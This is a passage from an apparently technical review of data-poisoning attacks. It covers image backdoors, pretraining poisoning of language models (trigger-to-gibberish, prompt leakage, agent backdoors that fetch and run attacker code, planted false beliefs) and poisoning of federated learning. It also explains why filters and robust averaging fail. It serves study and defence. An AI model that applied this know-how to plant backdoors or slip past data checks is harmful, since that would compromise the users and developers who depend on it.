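Spectral methods look for the same separation with principal component analysis. If a fraction α of the images in a class lies a distance d from the rest, the gap adds

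α(1 − α)d²

to the variance in that direction. Suppose the genuine activations have a variance of 4 in their widest direction and 1 along the gap, which is 10 units wide. Adding 500 poisoned images to 5,000 genuine ones adds about 8.3 along the gap, so the gap becomes the main direction. The owner can then remove the images that lie furthest along it. With only 50 poisoned images the gap adds about 1, and the main direction still reflects ordinary differences between signs. Clustering has a similar weakness when the poisoned group is very small.

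Trigger reconstruction works on the finished model and a small set of clean images. Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that would send images of any kind to a given class t. It minimises

Σ ℓ(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · Σ |m|

where p is the colour of the patch, m determines where and how strongly it covers the image, and λ penalises large patches. The owner repeats the search for every class. Turning a stop sign into a speed limit normally requires changing much of the image, so a class that needs only a tiny patch is suspicious. The owner can then stamp the reconstructed patch on clean images, keep their correct labels, and retrain the network to ignore it.

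All of these defences depend on assumptions that an attacker can break. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch, so it can miss a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warping of it. Tan and Shokri showed in 2019 that an attacker who controls training can penalise any difference between the activations of clean and triggered images. Qi and colleagues (2023) achieved a similar effect by changing only the data. They added the trigger to some extra images but left their labels correct, which kept the network from relying on the trigger alone and made the activations of clean and triggered images harder to separate. Clustering and spectral methods then became much less reliable.

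Trigger reconstruction cannot detect gradient matching, which uses no trigger. The poisoned images also belong to the class they are labelled with, so they do not necessarily form a separate group. As with the focused attack on SpamBayes, a direct test requires knowing the target.

### Models that become too sensitive

He et al. presented their own attack at the AAAI-26 conference. It leaves the network able to classify clean images but makes it very sensitive to small changes in them. They call it deferred poisoning because the harm appears when someone uses the model on images altered by fog, poor light or an attacker.

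The attack relies on curvature. If h is a small change to image x, the change in the loss is roughly

∇ℓ · h + ½ hᵀHh

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss with respect to the image and H contains its second derivatives. Even where the slope is almost zero, a large H means that a small change can cause a large error. For example, with a slope of zero, a change of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 10 adds 0.05 to the loss, but with curvature 1,000 it adds 5.

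He and colleagues train a network on both clean and noisy images, then adjust the noise to keep the loss low while increasing the curvature, and repeat the two steps. Calculating H in full took about 8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so they measure curvature along one direction at a time, which took about 0.008 seconds. The attacker needs access to the whole training set, but not to the victim's network.

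On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a poisoned ResNet-18 kept its clean accuracy of 72 percent, but the smallest change that DeepFool, an evasion method, needed to mislead it fell from 0.28 to 0.09 percent of the image's overall magnitude. On CIFAR-10, random Gaussian noise in the test images reduced the accuracy of a clean VGG16 network from 89 to 80 percent and the accuracy of a poisoned one from 75 to 45 percent.

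In these CIFAR-10 tests, the poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was also already 14 points lower, which undermines the claim that it performs normally during validation. The two other networks lost 5 points each on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on house numbers fell by 4 to 7 points. The attack was well hidden only on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 1 point or less.

Deferred poisoning is closer to an availability attack by NIST's criterion, since it affects inputs in general. But like a backdoor, it may do little harm until the inputs change, so a clean test set can miss it. An owner can detect it by adding mild noise to the test images and comparing the result with that of a model trained on trusted data. The same comparison might give a weak hint of some backdoors. In He et al.'s results, DeepFool needed a 15 to 46 percent smaller change for backdoored networks than for the clean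 one, although they write that backdoors don't make models more vulnerable.

Ordinary defences helped only partly. JPEG compression raised a poisoned ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 76 to 79 percent, but DeepFool could still change its predictions with perturbations only about half as large as those needed for a clean network. Training with a curvature penalty made the network more resistant to such perturbations than the clean one but reduced its accuracy to 71 percent.

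### Noise as protection for owners

Several of these results are discouraging for people who want to keep their photographs out of training data. Yu and colleagues mention a company that had gathered more than three billion face images without consent, and one person's noisy photographs would be a tiny fraction of such a collection. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues add that an owner can't change a picture after others have copied it, so the noise has to withstand every future removal method as well as today's. Artists who use tools such as Nightshade face the same difficulty.

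Low test accuracy also doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing from the protected pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on unlearnable data and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. An untrained network treated this way reached 36 percent accuracy. Networks trained on one type of noise, designed to increase the loss, reached 70 percent, so they had learned useful features. Error-minimising noise protected the images much better. Accuracy was 40 percent when each image had its own noise and 34 percent when all images in a class shared one pattern.

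The protection may also apply only to the task the owner had in mind. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained networks on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, to perform several tasks at once, including recognising the scene, estimating depth and dividing the image into regions. Noise from existing methods did little harm to the networks' performance. A pattern that reveals an image's class helps a network name the class but not find the edge of a table, so the network still has to learn from the picture.

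Ye and colleagues propose measuring protection by how much the training loss changes when they slightly alter the weights of one layer. For most methods, the loss changed unusually little in networks trained on unlearnable images. Noise based on adversarial examples greatly reduced test accuracy but did not have this effect, which fits the finding that such noise leaves useful features in the network. An owner who judges protection by test accuracy alone may therefore choose the wrong method.

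Zhe and Sakuma point out that detection can still serve an owner's purpose. If a company identifies a poisoned source and discards it, the owner's photographs stay out of the model, even though a saboteur would have failed.

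## Language models poisoned during pretraining

Developers train large language models mainly on text from the public web, and they collect far more than anyone could read. An attacker who publishes text online may therefore be able to influence a model without access to the company that builds it. Experiments from 2025 suggest that for some simple backdoors, an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on the poison fraction. Earlier studies measured the threat by the poison fraction, which made large models look safe because even 0.1 percent of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

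### From a web page to a training set

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches it to predict each token from those before it. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). By this rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens.

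Developers build pretraining datasets from web pages downloaded by crawlers and from collections such as Wikipedia. They use software to remove duplicates and low-quality pages, but checking every document by hand is virtually impossible. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, write a post on Reddit or fill a website with a billion tokens of text.

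Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which can capture malicious edits before editors reverse them. Carlini and colleagues estimated conservatively that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia in this way. Wikipedia makes up 4.3 percent of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker could in theory control almost 0.3 percent of that dataset through Wikipedia alone. That would take an enormous number of edits, but an attacker may need far fewer.

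The next stage, post-training, is harder for an outsider to poison. The developer turns the pretrained model into a chatbot or an agent, usually with smaller datasets that staff selected privately. An attacker who can poison only web text therefore needs the effect to survive post-training.

### A trigger followed by gibberish

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text,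 and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, which gives these poison fractions:

- 600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035 percent
- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

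In the largest model's data, only about one token in 620,000 came from the attacker.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the i-th of n tokens a probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, the perplexity of the text is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than fluent text. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and calculated how much the trigger raised the perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

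The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Large and small models also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, when they had processed the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. If the attack had required poisoning a fixed 0.1 percent of the training data, as earlier work assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model.

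A likely reason is that the trigger appears in no clean document, so training on more clean documents doesn't teach the model to continue normally after the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poison.

They call this a denial-of-service attack, and the output does resemble an availability failure because gibberish is unusable. In NIST's terms, however, it is a backdoor and therefore an integrity attack, because the model writes normally without the trigger. The distinction matters less if the trigger appears in many prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe a publisher that puts the trigger on its own web pages so that a chatbot that retrieves one can no longer produce meaningful text, which would make the chatbot useless to people who rely on those pages.

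In a second set of experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. To save computation, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved intermediate version. They varied how often poisoned examples appeared and how many appeared in the same training step. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate. When more of them appeared in the same step, the model needed more in total to learn the switch, perhaps because it has to update its weights on poisoned examples a certain number of times. In one backdoored model, accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most 1 percentage point.

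These results are a limited guide to real attacks. Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data, so they didn't test whether it would get past a developer's data cleaning. Their largest model is also far smaller than today's leading ones, although they found no trend between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, which is some evidence that size offers no protection.

Gibberish and German are also easy behaviours to learn and to measure. A backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests can't be tested during pretraining, because a model without safety training may complete such requests anyway, so the researchers planted that backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But an outsider would find it harder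 to get examples into a fine-tuning dataset than onto the web.

### Random text without a trigger

Gibberish does much less harm without a trigger. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added random tokens to the 8 billion tokens of OpenWebText and trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on the result. The random tokens simulated the garbled pages that crawlers pick up because of decoding errors and neglected websites.

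The researchers measured next-token loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on clean text. The loss rose by 0.2 percent when random tokens made up 5 percent of the data, and by about 1 percent when they made up 20 percent. For a model with a loss of 3, a 1 percent rise increases perplexity from 20.1 to 20.7. Part of the increase arose because every model trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on noisy data processed less clean text. The gap shrank when the researchers corrected for this.

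Ru and colleagues explain the result by assuming that random text and real text never share the same context. If a fraction α of the data is noise, the training loss is

(1 − α) · (loss on real text) + α · (loss on noise)

A sufficiently flexible model can fit the noise without getting worse at predicting real text, because the preceding tokens indicate which of the two comes next. This lets it reduce the two terms separately. The gibberish backdoor probably relies on the same separation. The trigger marks where ordinary text ends and random tokens begin, so the model can learn to produce gibberish only there. The noisiest dataset contained about 2 billion random tokens, nearly 5,000 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents did, but they were not tied to a trigger.

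The noise also had little effect on other tasks. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal features and tested them on four text-classification tasks. With a linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.2 percent for the clean model and 71.3 percent for the one with 20 percent noise.

In a separate test, accuracy fell to 69.8 percent when the noise tokens came from a bell curve, so that a narrow range of the vocabulary dominated. This model had a lower loss on clean text than one trained on the same share of evenly distributed noise. Next-token loss can therefore fail to reflect some harm, but the evidence is weak because accuracy didn't fall when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier.

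An attacker would apparently have to supply much more than 20 percent of a language model's training data to ruin it with random text. Ru and colleagues tested only small models, with up to 774 million parameters, but the attack looks even less practical against larger ones, because a fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would be 52 billion tokens.

### What survives later training

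Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after its developer turns it into a chatbot. They pretrained models with roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then applied two common forms of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Both included examples of safe behaviour.

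The researchers tried four attacks, each with poisoned documents written as conversations:

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | The model writes gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Context extraction | The model repeats its prompt, including private instructions | Yes | Models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
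| Jailbreaking | The model complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | The model prefers a chosen product or accepts a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Jailbreaking may have failed because safety training deals directly with harmful requests, which would counteract the poison even without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models with so little pretraining weren't capable enough to learn such a complex behaviour. The trigger still often made the answers incoherent.

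Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors can survive safety training. But they planted those backdoors by fine-tuning a model on large amounts of poisoned data after pretraining, which is difficult for an outsider.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the denial-of-service attack at lower poison fractions. It was about as effective at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent, and clearly persisted at 0.001 percent, or one million tokens. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, report in an appendix that their own pretraining attacks did not survive post-training. They did not assess realistic safety training, however, so their result is weak evidence that later training would remove such backdoors. The format of the poison may have made a difference, since conversations resemble post-training data more closely than ordinary web text does.

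Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could instil a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server whenever the trigger appears. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them as agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. This post-training used only clean data and ended with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software could check.

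They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will come across it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can occur naturally on that company's computers. The agent attempted each test prompt 32 times, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. The table shows the results at a poison fraction of 0.1 percent.

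| Model size | Success with rare string | Success with file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The repeated attempts account for much of these figures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³². A result of 92.7 percent then corresponds to about 8 percent per attempt, and 10.5 percent to about 0.35 percent. Those rates are still serious for an agent that many people use every day, because the attacker needs only one success.

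This backdoor rarely worked until post-training taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.0 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

The results in the table come from documents that described the malicious rule in ordinary prose. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were less effective, achieving only 3.2 percent with the file-path trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule from the prose as if it were a fact, and that clean post-training never corrects it. The model also responded to file paths it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general pattern.

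Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, versus 58.3 percent for a clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks, no poisoned model issued the malicious command.

However, a small, fixed number of documents did not make this backdoor reliable. In one series of runs with the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0 percent at a poison fraction of 0.1 percent to 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably made the models of Souly and colleagues produce gibberish. The success rate was even lower, at 0.8 percent, in the run with a poison fraction of 0.01 percent, so chance clearly affects individual runs. But the overall decline suggests that an attacker may need more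 poison for a complex behaviour, or for one that has to survive post-training.

### False claims and medical advice

Belief manipulation is targeted poisoning without a trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the chosen subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and the poisoned conversations always favoured the attacker's choice. After post-training, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California. They measured the overall effect by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, so their results show a shift in the model's preferences but not how often a user would read the false claim.

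False medical claims could do more harm. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted medical misinformation into a training dataset. Harmful completions of adversarial prompts increased by 4.8 percent when misinformation made up 0.001 percent of the data, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Performance on standard language benchmarks did not change. The increase is small compared with the success rates of the best backdoors, but the attack requires no trigger, so a patient could receive bad advice by asking an ordinary question.

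General benchmarks probably missed the damage because few of their questions concern the falsified topics. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, describes thorough expert screening of training data as impractical and prohibitively expensive. It also warns that people may mistake the effects of poisoned training for an attack on the running model. A hospital that made this mistake might look for an intruder and keep using the faulty model.

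Alber and colleagues developed software that checks the medical claims in a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The software flags claims that the graph doesn't support. It caught 91.9 percent of harmful content, and 81.3 percent of what it flagged was harmful. At those rates, a test with 100 harmful answers would produce about 113 warnings, 21 of them false alarms.

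The proportion of alarms that are false depends on how common harmful answers are. A hospital whose model rarely gives bad advice would probably see a higher proportion than in the test. The graph also needs regular updates, or it will flag correct claims about new treatments. Its main advantage is that it can catch errors whether they come from an attacker, an outdated web page or the model's tendency to make things up.

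### Filters, deduplication and trigger search

Developers would rather remove poison before training, for example with a perplexity filter, which scores each document with an existing language model and discards those that are too improbable. Zhang and colleagues accept that such filters may detect their denial-of-service documents, and that toxicity filters might catch some of the jailbreaking examples. But developers don't always filter every source. OLMo's developers, for instance, did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

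Filtering random text out of the data helps defend against backdoors made from gibberish. A developer might skip this step to save money, since Ru and colleagues found that random text reduces accuracy only slightly. A perplexity filter is less useful against other attacks, because the documents used for belief manipulation and context extraction are ordinary English, as are the prose documents that Hu and colleagues used.

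Filtering is also difficult because an attack can succeed with so few poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker needs 250 to reach the training data. If a filter removes 90 percent of poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish 2,500, and if it removes 99 percent, 25,000. The filter makes the attack more laborious and easier to notice, but doesn't rule it out.

False alarms make it hard to tell whether an attack has taken place. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study would have trained on 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them would flag 260,000 clean documents. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents would be poisoned. The developer could delete all the flagged documents, but could hardly have people read them all for signs of an attack.

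Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so it can stop an attacker who publishes the same page many times. It is unlikely to stop the attacks described here, because the poisoned documents share little except the trigger and the behaviour that follows it. Souly and colleagues gave each document a different opening and different random tokens, and Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style.

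A developer could look for rare strings that recur in unrelated documents, but the web contains many harmless ones, such as product codes. A common file path would not stand out at all. Souly and colleagues describe the attack in *Winter Soldier* (2026), by Bouaziz and colleagues, as teaching a model to respond to particular prompts that never appear in its training data, so searching the data would not find those prompts.

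Reconstructing a trigger from the finished model, as Neural Cleanse does for images, is harder with text because words are discrete, so a search can't change them in small steps as it can a patch's colours. Trying every possibility isn't feasible either, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. A method published by Liu and colleagues in 2022 optimises a probability for each candidate word instead of choosing words outright.

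The defender also has to know what behaviour to look for. Neural Cleanse can try a classifier's classes one by one, but a language model has far too many possible outputs for that. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a malicious command is harder to spot if the defender doesn't know it in advance. A search for triggers also can't find false beliefs that were planted without one.

Further training on clean text may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison, the language-switching backdoor slowly became less reliable. However, phrases similar to the trigger, which had sometimes activated the backdoor at first, soon rarely did. A tester who tries many phrases would then be less likely to discover the backdoor, even though the exact trigger still works.

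There is little evidence on how well these defences work against pretraining attacks. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues called for tests of different filtering strategies. Two years later, Hu and colleagues argued that their poison would be hard to filter because it is rare and looks ordinary, but did not measure how much of it any filter would remove. Developers could measure this by planting harmless backdoors in their own training data, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and checking which still work after training.

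Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do. A developer can run it in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures don't depend on finding the trigger, because the attack still requires the agent to issue the malicious command. They offer little protection against a false medical answer, which causes harm when someone believes it.

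## Models updated continuously from many contributors

The language models in the previous section trained on a fixed dataset, so the attacker had to prepare all the poison in advance. Other models keep training as new data or updates arrive. A regular contributor to such a model may be able to watch it change and adjust the poison in response. An availability attack can then be as hard to notice as the boiling-frog attack on the network detector, even though it aims to degrade the whole model.

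Google uses federated learning, one form of this training, to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard. Each round works as follows:

1. The server picks some of the contributors, called clients, and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. The client sends back an update, which is the change in each of the model's weights.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

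The data never leave the client, which protects privacy but also stops the server from inspecting them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, distinguish two ways to exploit this. In data poisoning, the attacker feeds false examples to the client's software, which calculates the update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and can send any update. A classifier that trains on a stream of data is exposed mainly to data poisoning, because contributors send examples and the owner calculates the updates.

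### Averages that resist extreme values

Suppose five clients send the values 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and −10 for one weight. Their average is about −1.99, so a single client has overwhelmed the other four. Robust averaging limits this influence:

- The median is the middle value, 0.01.
- A trimmed mean drops the m highest and m lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. With m = 1, the result is again 0.01.
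- A norm limit applies to the whole update. If the update's length ‖u‖ is greater than a limit τ, the server multiplies the update by τ/‖u‖. For a model with only this weight and a limit of 0.05, the −10 becomes −0.05 and the average is 0.002.

Another method, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several such updates. All these methods work well against a value like −10. They are less useful when harmful updates resemble honest ones, which vary a lot because each client trains on different examples.

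### A small shift that cancels learning

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker can do serious damage while staying within this normal variation. Suppose the honest updates to one weight have an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If 20 percent of clients send −0.04, which is one standard deviation below the average, the mean update is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × (−0.04) = 0

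Training no longer improves the weight, even though none of the attackers' values is an outlier. If the values follow a bell curve, about six of every 40 honest clients send a value below −0.04.

Robust averaging makes this example worse. With 40 honest clients and 10 attackers, a trimmed mean that drops ten values from each end comes to about −0.006, as does the median, so the weight now moves in the wrong direction. Trimming removes ten honest values from the top, but about six honest values and only four of the attackers' from the bottom.

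Krum offers no better protection. The average squared difference between two honest values is 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation, and the average between an honest value and the attackers' value is the same. Because the attackers' updates are also identical to one another, Krum tends to choose one of them. A norm limit wouldn't help either, because if every weight followed this pattern, the attackers' updates would be shorter than most honest ones.

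More generally, suppose a share ε of the clients sends μ − zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. The mean update is then about μ − εzσ, and learning stops when z = μ/(εσ). When honest clients agree more closely, σ is smaller compared with μ, so the attackers need a larger z, which makes their updates easier to detect. Baruch and colleagues found that their attack did less harm on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10 photographs, and suggest that this is because clients agree sooner on an easy task.

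The attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's updates, because the compromised clients can calculate honest updates from their own data and estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each weight from those. In the experiments, they then moved every weight in the same direction, which opposes learning for some weights and overshoots for others.

Baruch and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients. When 20 percent of the clients shifted their updates by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 28 percent with plain averaging, 45 percent with a trimmed mean, 66 percent with Krum, and 52 percent with Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean. These falls must be relative, because the network reached only 59.6 percent accuracy without the attack. That leaves an accuracy of about 43 percent with plain averaging and 20 percent with Krum. The clients in this test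 had similar data, but in federated learning data differ more between clients, which makes malicious updates harder to detect.

A rule that rejects any model less accurate than its predecessor wouldn't detect this attack, because accuracy can stay low without falling. Baruch and colleagues expect the server's owner to notice anyway and start excluding groups of clients until training recovers. That seems likely if accuracy stays at 20 percent. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an owner whose model reaches 80 percent may never learn that 85 percent was possible. A small, permanent loss can therefore go unnoticed for longer than a large one, and it may be enough for a competitor who wants to make the service slightly worse.

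### Accuracy that holds and then collapses

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that keeps accuracy almost constant until a single training step ruins the model. As in *Witches' Brew*, the attack depends on how closely two gradients align. The gradient on a new batch of data usually points in a similar direction to the gradient on validation data, so training on the batch also reduces the validation loss. During a preparation phase, the attacker pushes the weights towards a point where the two gradients strongly oppose each other for one particular future batch, while keeping the current loss low. When that batch arrives, training on it severely damages the model, even if the batch is clean.

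Pang and colleagues tested this in a simulation of federated learning. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 passes through the data, then ran the preparation for two more passes, or 1,000 steps. They limited the length of every update to 10.

| Attack | Accuracy before the final batch | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned batch, no preparation | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Preparation, then one clean batch | 82.09% | 27.66% |

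The preparation lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, which an owner could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Without the limit on length, the attacker didn't need the preparation, because a single poisoned batch with a greatly enlarged update reduced accuracy to 10 percent, the level of random guessing. The preparation is mainly useful for getting around the limit. A stricter limit reduces the damage. The same attack left accuracy at 69.5 percent with a limit of 1 and at 81 percent with a limit of 0.1. However, strict limits also slow learning from honest data.

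The attacker in this simulation had to know the final batch in advance, see the model at every step and determine the combined update from all clients. The attack was much weaker on a simulated data stream, where the attacker could only add faint noise to images. With noise of up to 16/255, accuracy fell from 80.0 to 71.1 percent in the final step, compared with a fall from 83.4 to 80.9 percent without preparation. Pang and colleagues achieved a somewhat larger drop by also raising the training algorithm's momentum, which someone who only supplies data can't do.

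They argue that the collapse comes too quickly for a monitor to prevent. This matters most for a system that puts each update into use immediately. An owner who tests every new version first can discard the broken one. The version just before the collapse still scores 82 percent, but the same batch could ruin it again, so the owner has to go back to a version from before the preparation.

### Harmful updates turned into training data

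Attackers who can send only data are weaker because not every update corresponds to a possible training example. A CIFAR-10 image has far fewer colour values than a typical network has weights. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how closely images can reproduce the effect of a harmful update. They borrowed a technique from privacy attacks, which reconstruct private images from the gradients that a client sends. At every training step, their attacker

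1. uses a separate set of similar images to estimate the honest gradients,
2. calculates a harmful gradient, for example with the method from *A Little Is Enough*,
3. adjusts the pixels of some new images until training on them produces nearly the same gradient, and
4. adds these images to the next batch.

The attack ruined three of four training runs of a small CIFAR-10 network when poisoned images made up 1 percent of each batch. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first time that poisoning a minority of the data has reduced a neural network to random guessing. The unlearnable images described earlier can do similar damage, but only when the attacker alters nearly all of the training images.

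Multi-Krum didn't reliably stop the attack. The researchers applied it to the gradients of individual images and set it to tolerate 10 percent poison. At 5 percent poison, it still accepted 91 percent of the poisoned images, and accuracy fell sharply. It accepted almost none of the images made by a cruder attack, which tries to reverse the honest gradient.

The choice of training algorithm made more difference. The successful attacks were against plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales each step, so a harmful gradient can't move the weights as far. With Adam and 1 percent poison, the best validation accuracy was 66.3 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for a clean model. At 20 percent poison it was 62.1 percent, and the network took 22 passes through the data to reach its best result instead of four, so the attack mainly wasted the owner's time and computing power.

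The poisoned images are valid image files, but they don't have to look like real photographs. The attack became less effective when Bouaziz and colleagues required the images to stay close to real ones. The researchers call their threat model impractical for now because the attacker has to know the current weights and insert new images at every step.

### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that studies of federated learning assume far too many attackers. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of the clients would control 250 million phones. They consider 0.1 percent of clients a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. Even 0.01 percent of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 for a cheap phone,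 excluding the cost of modifying the software.

They tested these shares on three datasets with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, of which the server chose 25 or 50 per round. At the realistic maximum share, a trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and a norm limit each kept the loss of accuracy to 1 percentage point or less. They also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients compromised, to see whether slow poisoning would succeed. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected, while accuracy with the norm limit fell by less than 5 percentage points.

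The claim by Shejwalkar and colleagues that even plain averaging is highly robust is less convincing. Model poisoning by 0.01 percent of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 76.4 percent on shopping records. Elsewhere, the researchers themselves call a fall from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent significant for a commercial service. On handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in its introduction but about 2 points in its results.

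The paper's measure also makes plain averaging look safer than it is. It is the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that an attacker destroys halfway through training is still scored on its earlier performance. With 50 clients per round and 0.01 percent of clients compromised, the server picks a compromised client about once every 200 rounds. If it picked 5,000 clients per round, which the paper mentions as a possible size for real systems, it would pick at least one compromised client in about 39 percent of rounds, and the attacker would have many more chances to ruin the model early.

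Data poisoning is easier to contain. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that its effect depends partly on how many false examples each client supplies, so they recommend limiting how much data each client can train on. The server can't check this amount directly, but the software on the device can enforce the limit unless the attacker has broken into it.

Some federated systems connect a few dozen banks or hospitals instead of millions of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning by a small share of users had no effect on these systems. They dismiss model poisoning because an attacker would have to hack a professionally run organisation or persuade it to break a contract. That may be rare, but one compromised hospital in a group of 20 would be 5 percent of the clients. In the experiments by Baruch and colleagues, compromising 5 percent of the clients reduced accuracy by 33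 percent when the server used Krum.

Bouaziz and colleagues dispute the view that data poisoning does only limited harm, and name Shejwalkar and colleagues among those who hold it. But their experiments don't refute the findings on large federated systems, because their smallest poison fraction is ten times the realistic maximum for data poisoning and their attacker contributes to every batch. Shejwalkar and colleagues also rule out an attacker who can read the current weights but can only send data, since on a phone anyone able to read the weights could send false updates directly. Such an attacker is more plausible in a project that accepts public data and publishes its weights after every update.

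### Which attacks robust averaging stops

The table compares the experimental results. "Not tested" means that the study in that row didn't try the method.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | Krum or Multi-Krum | Norm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
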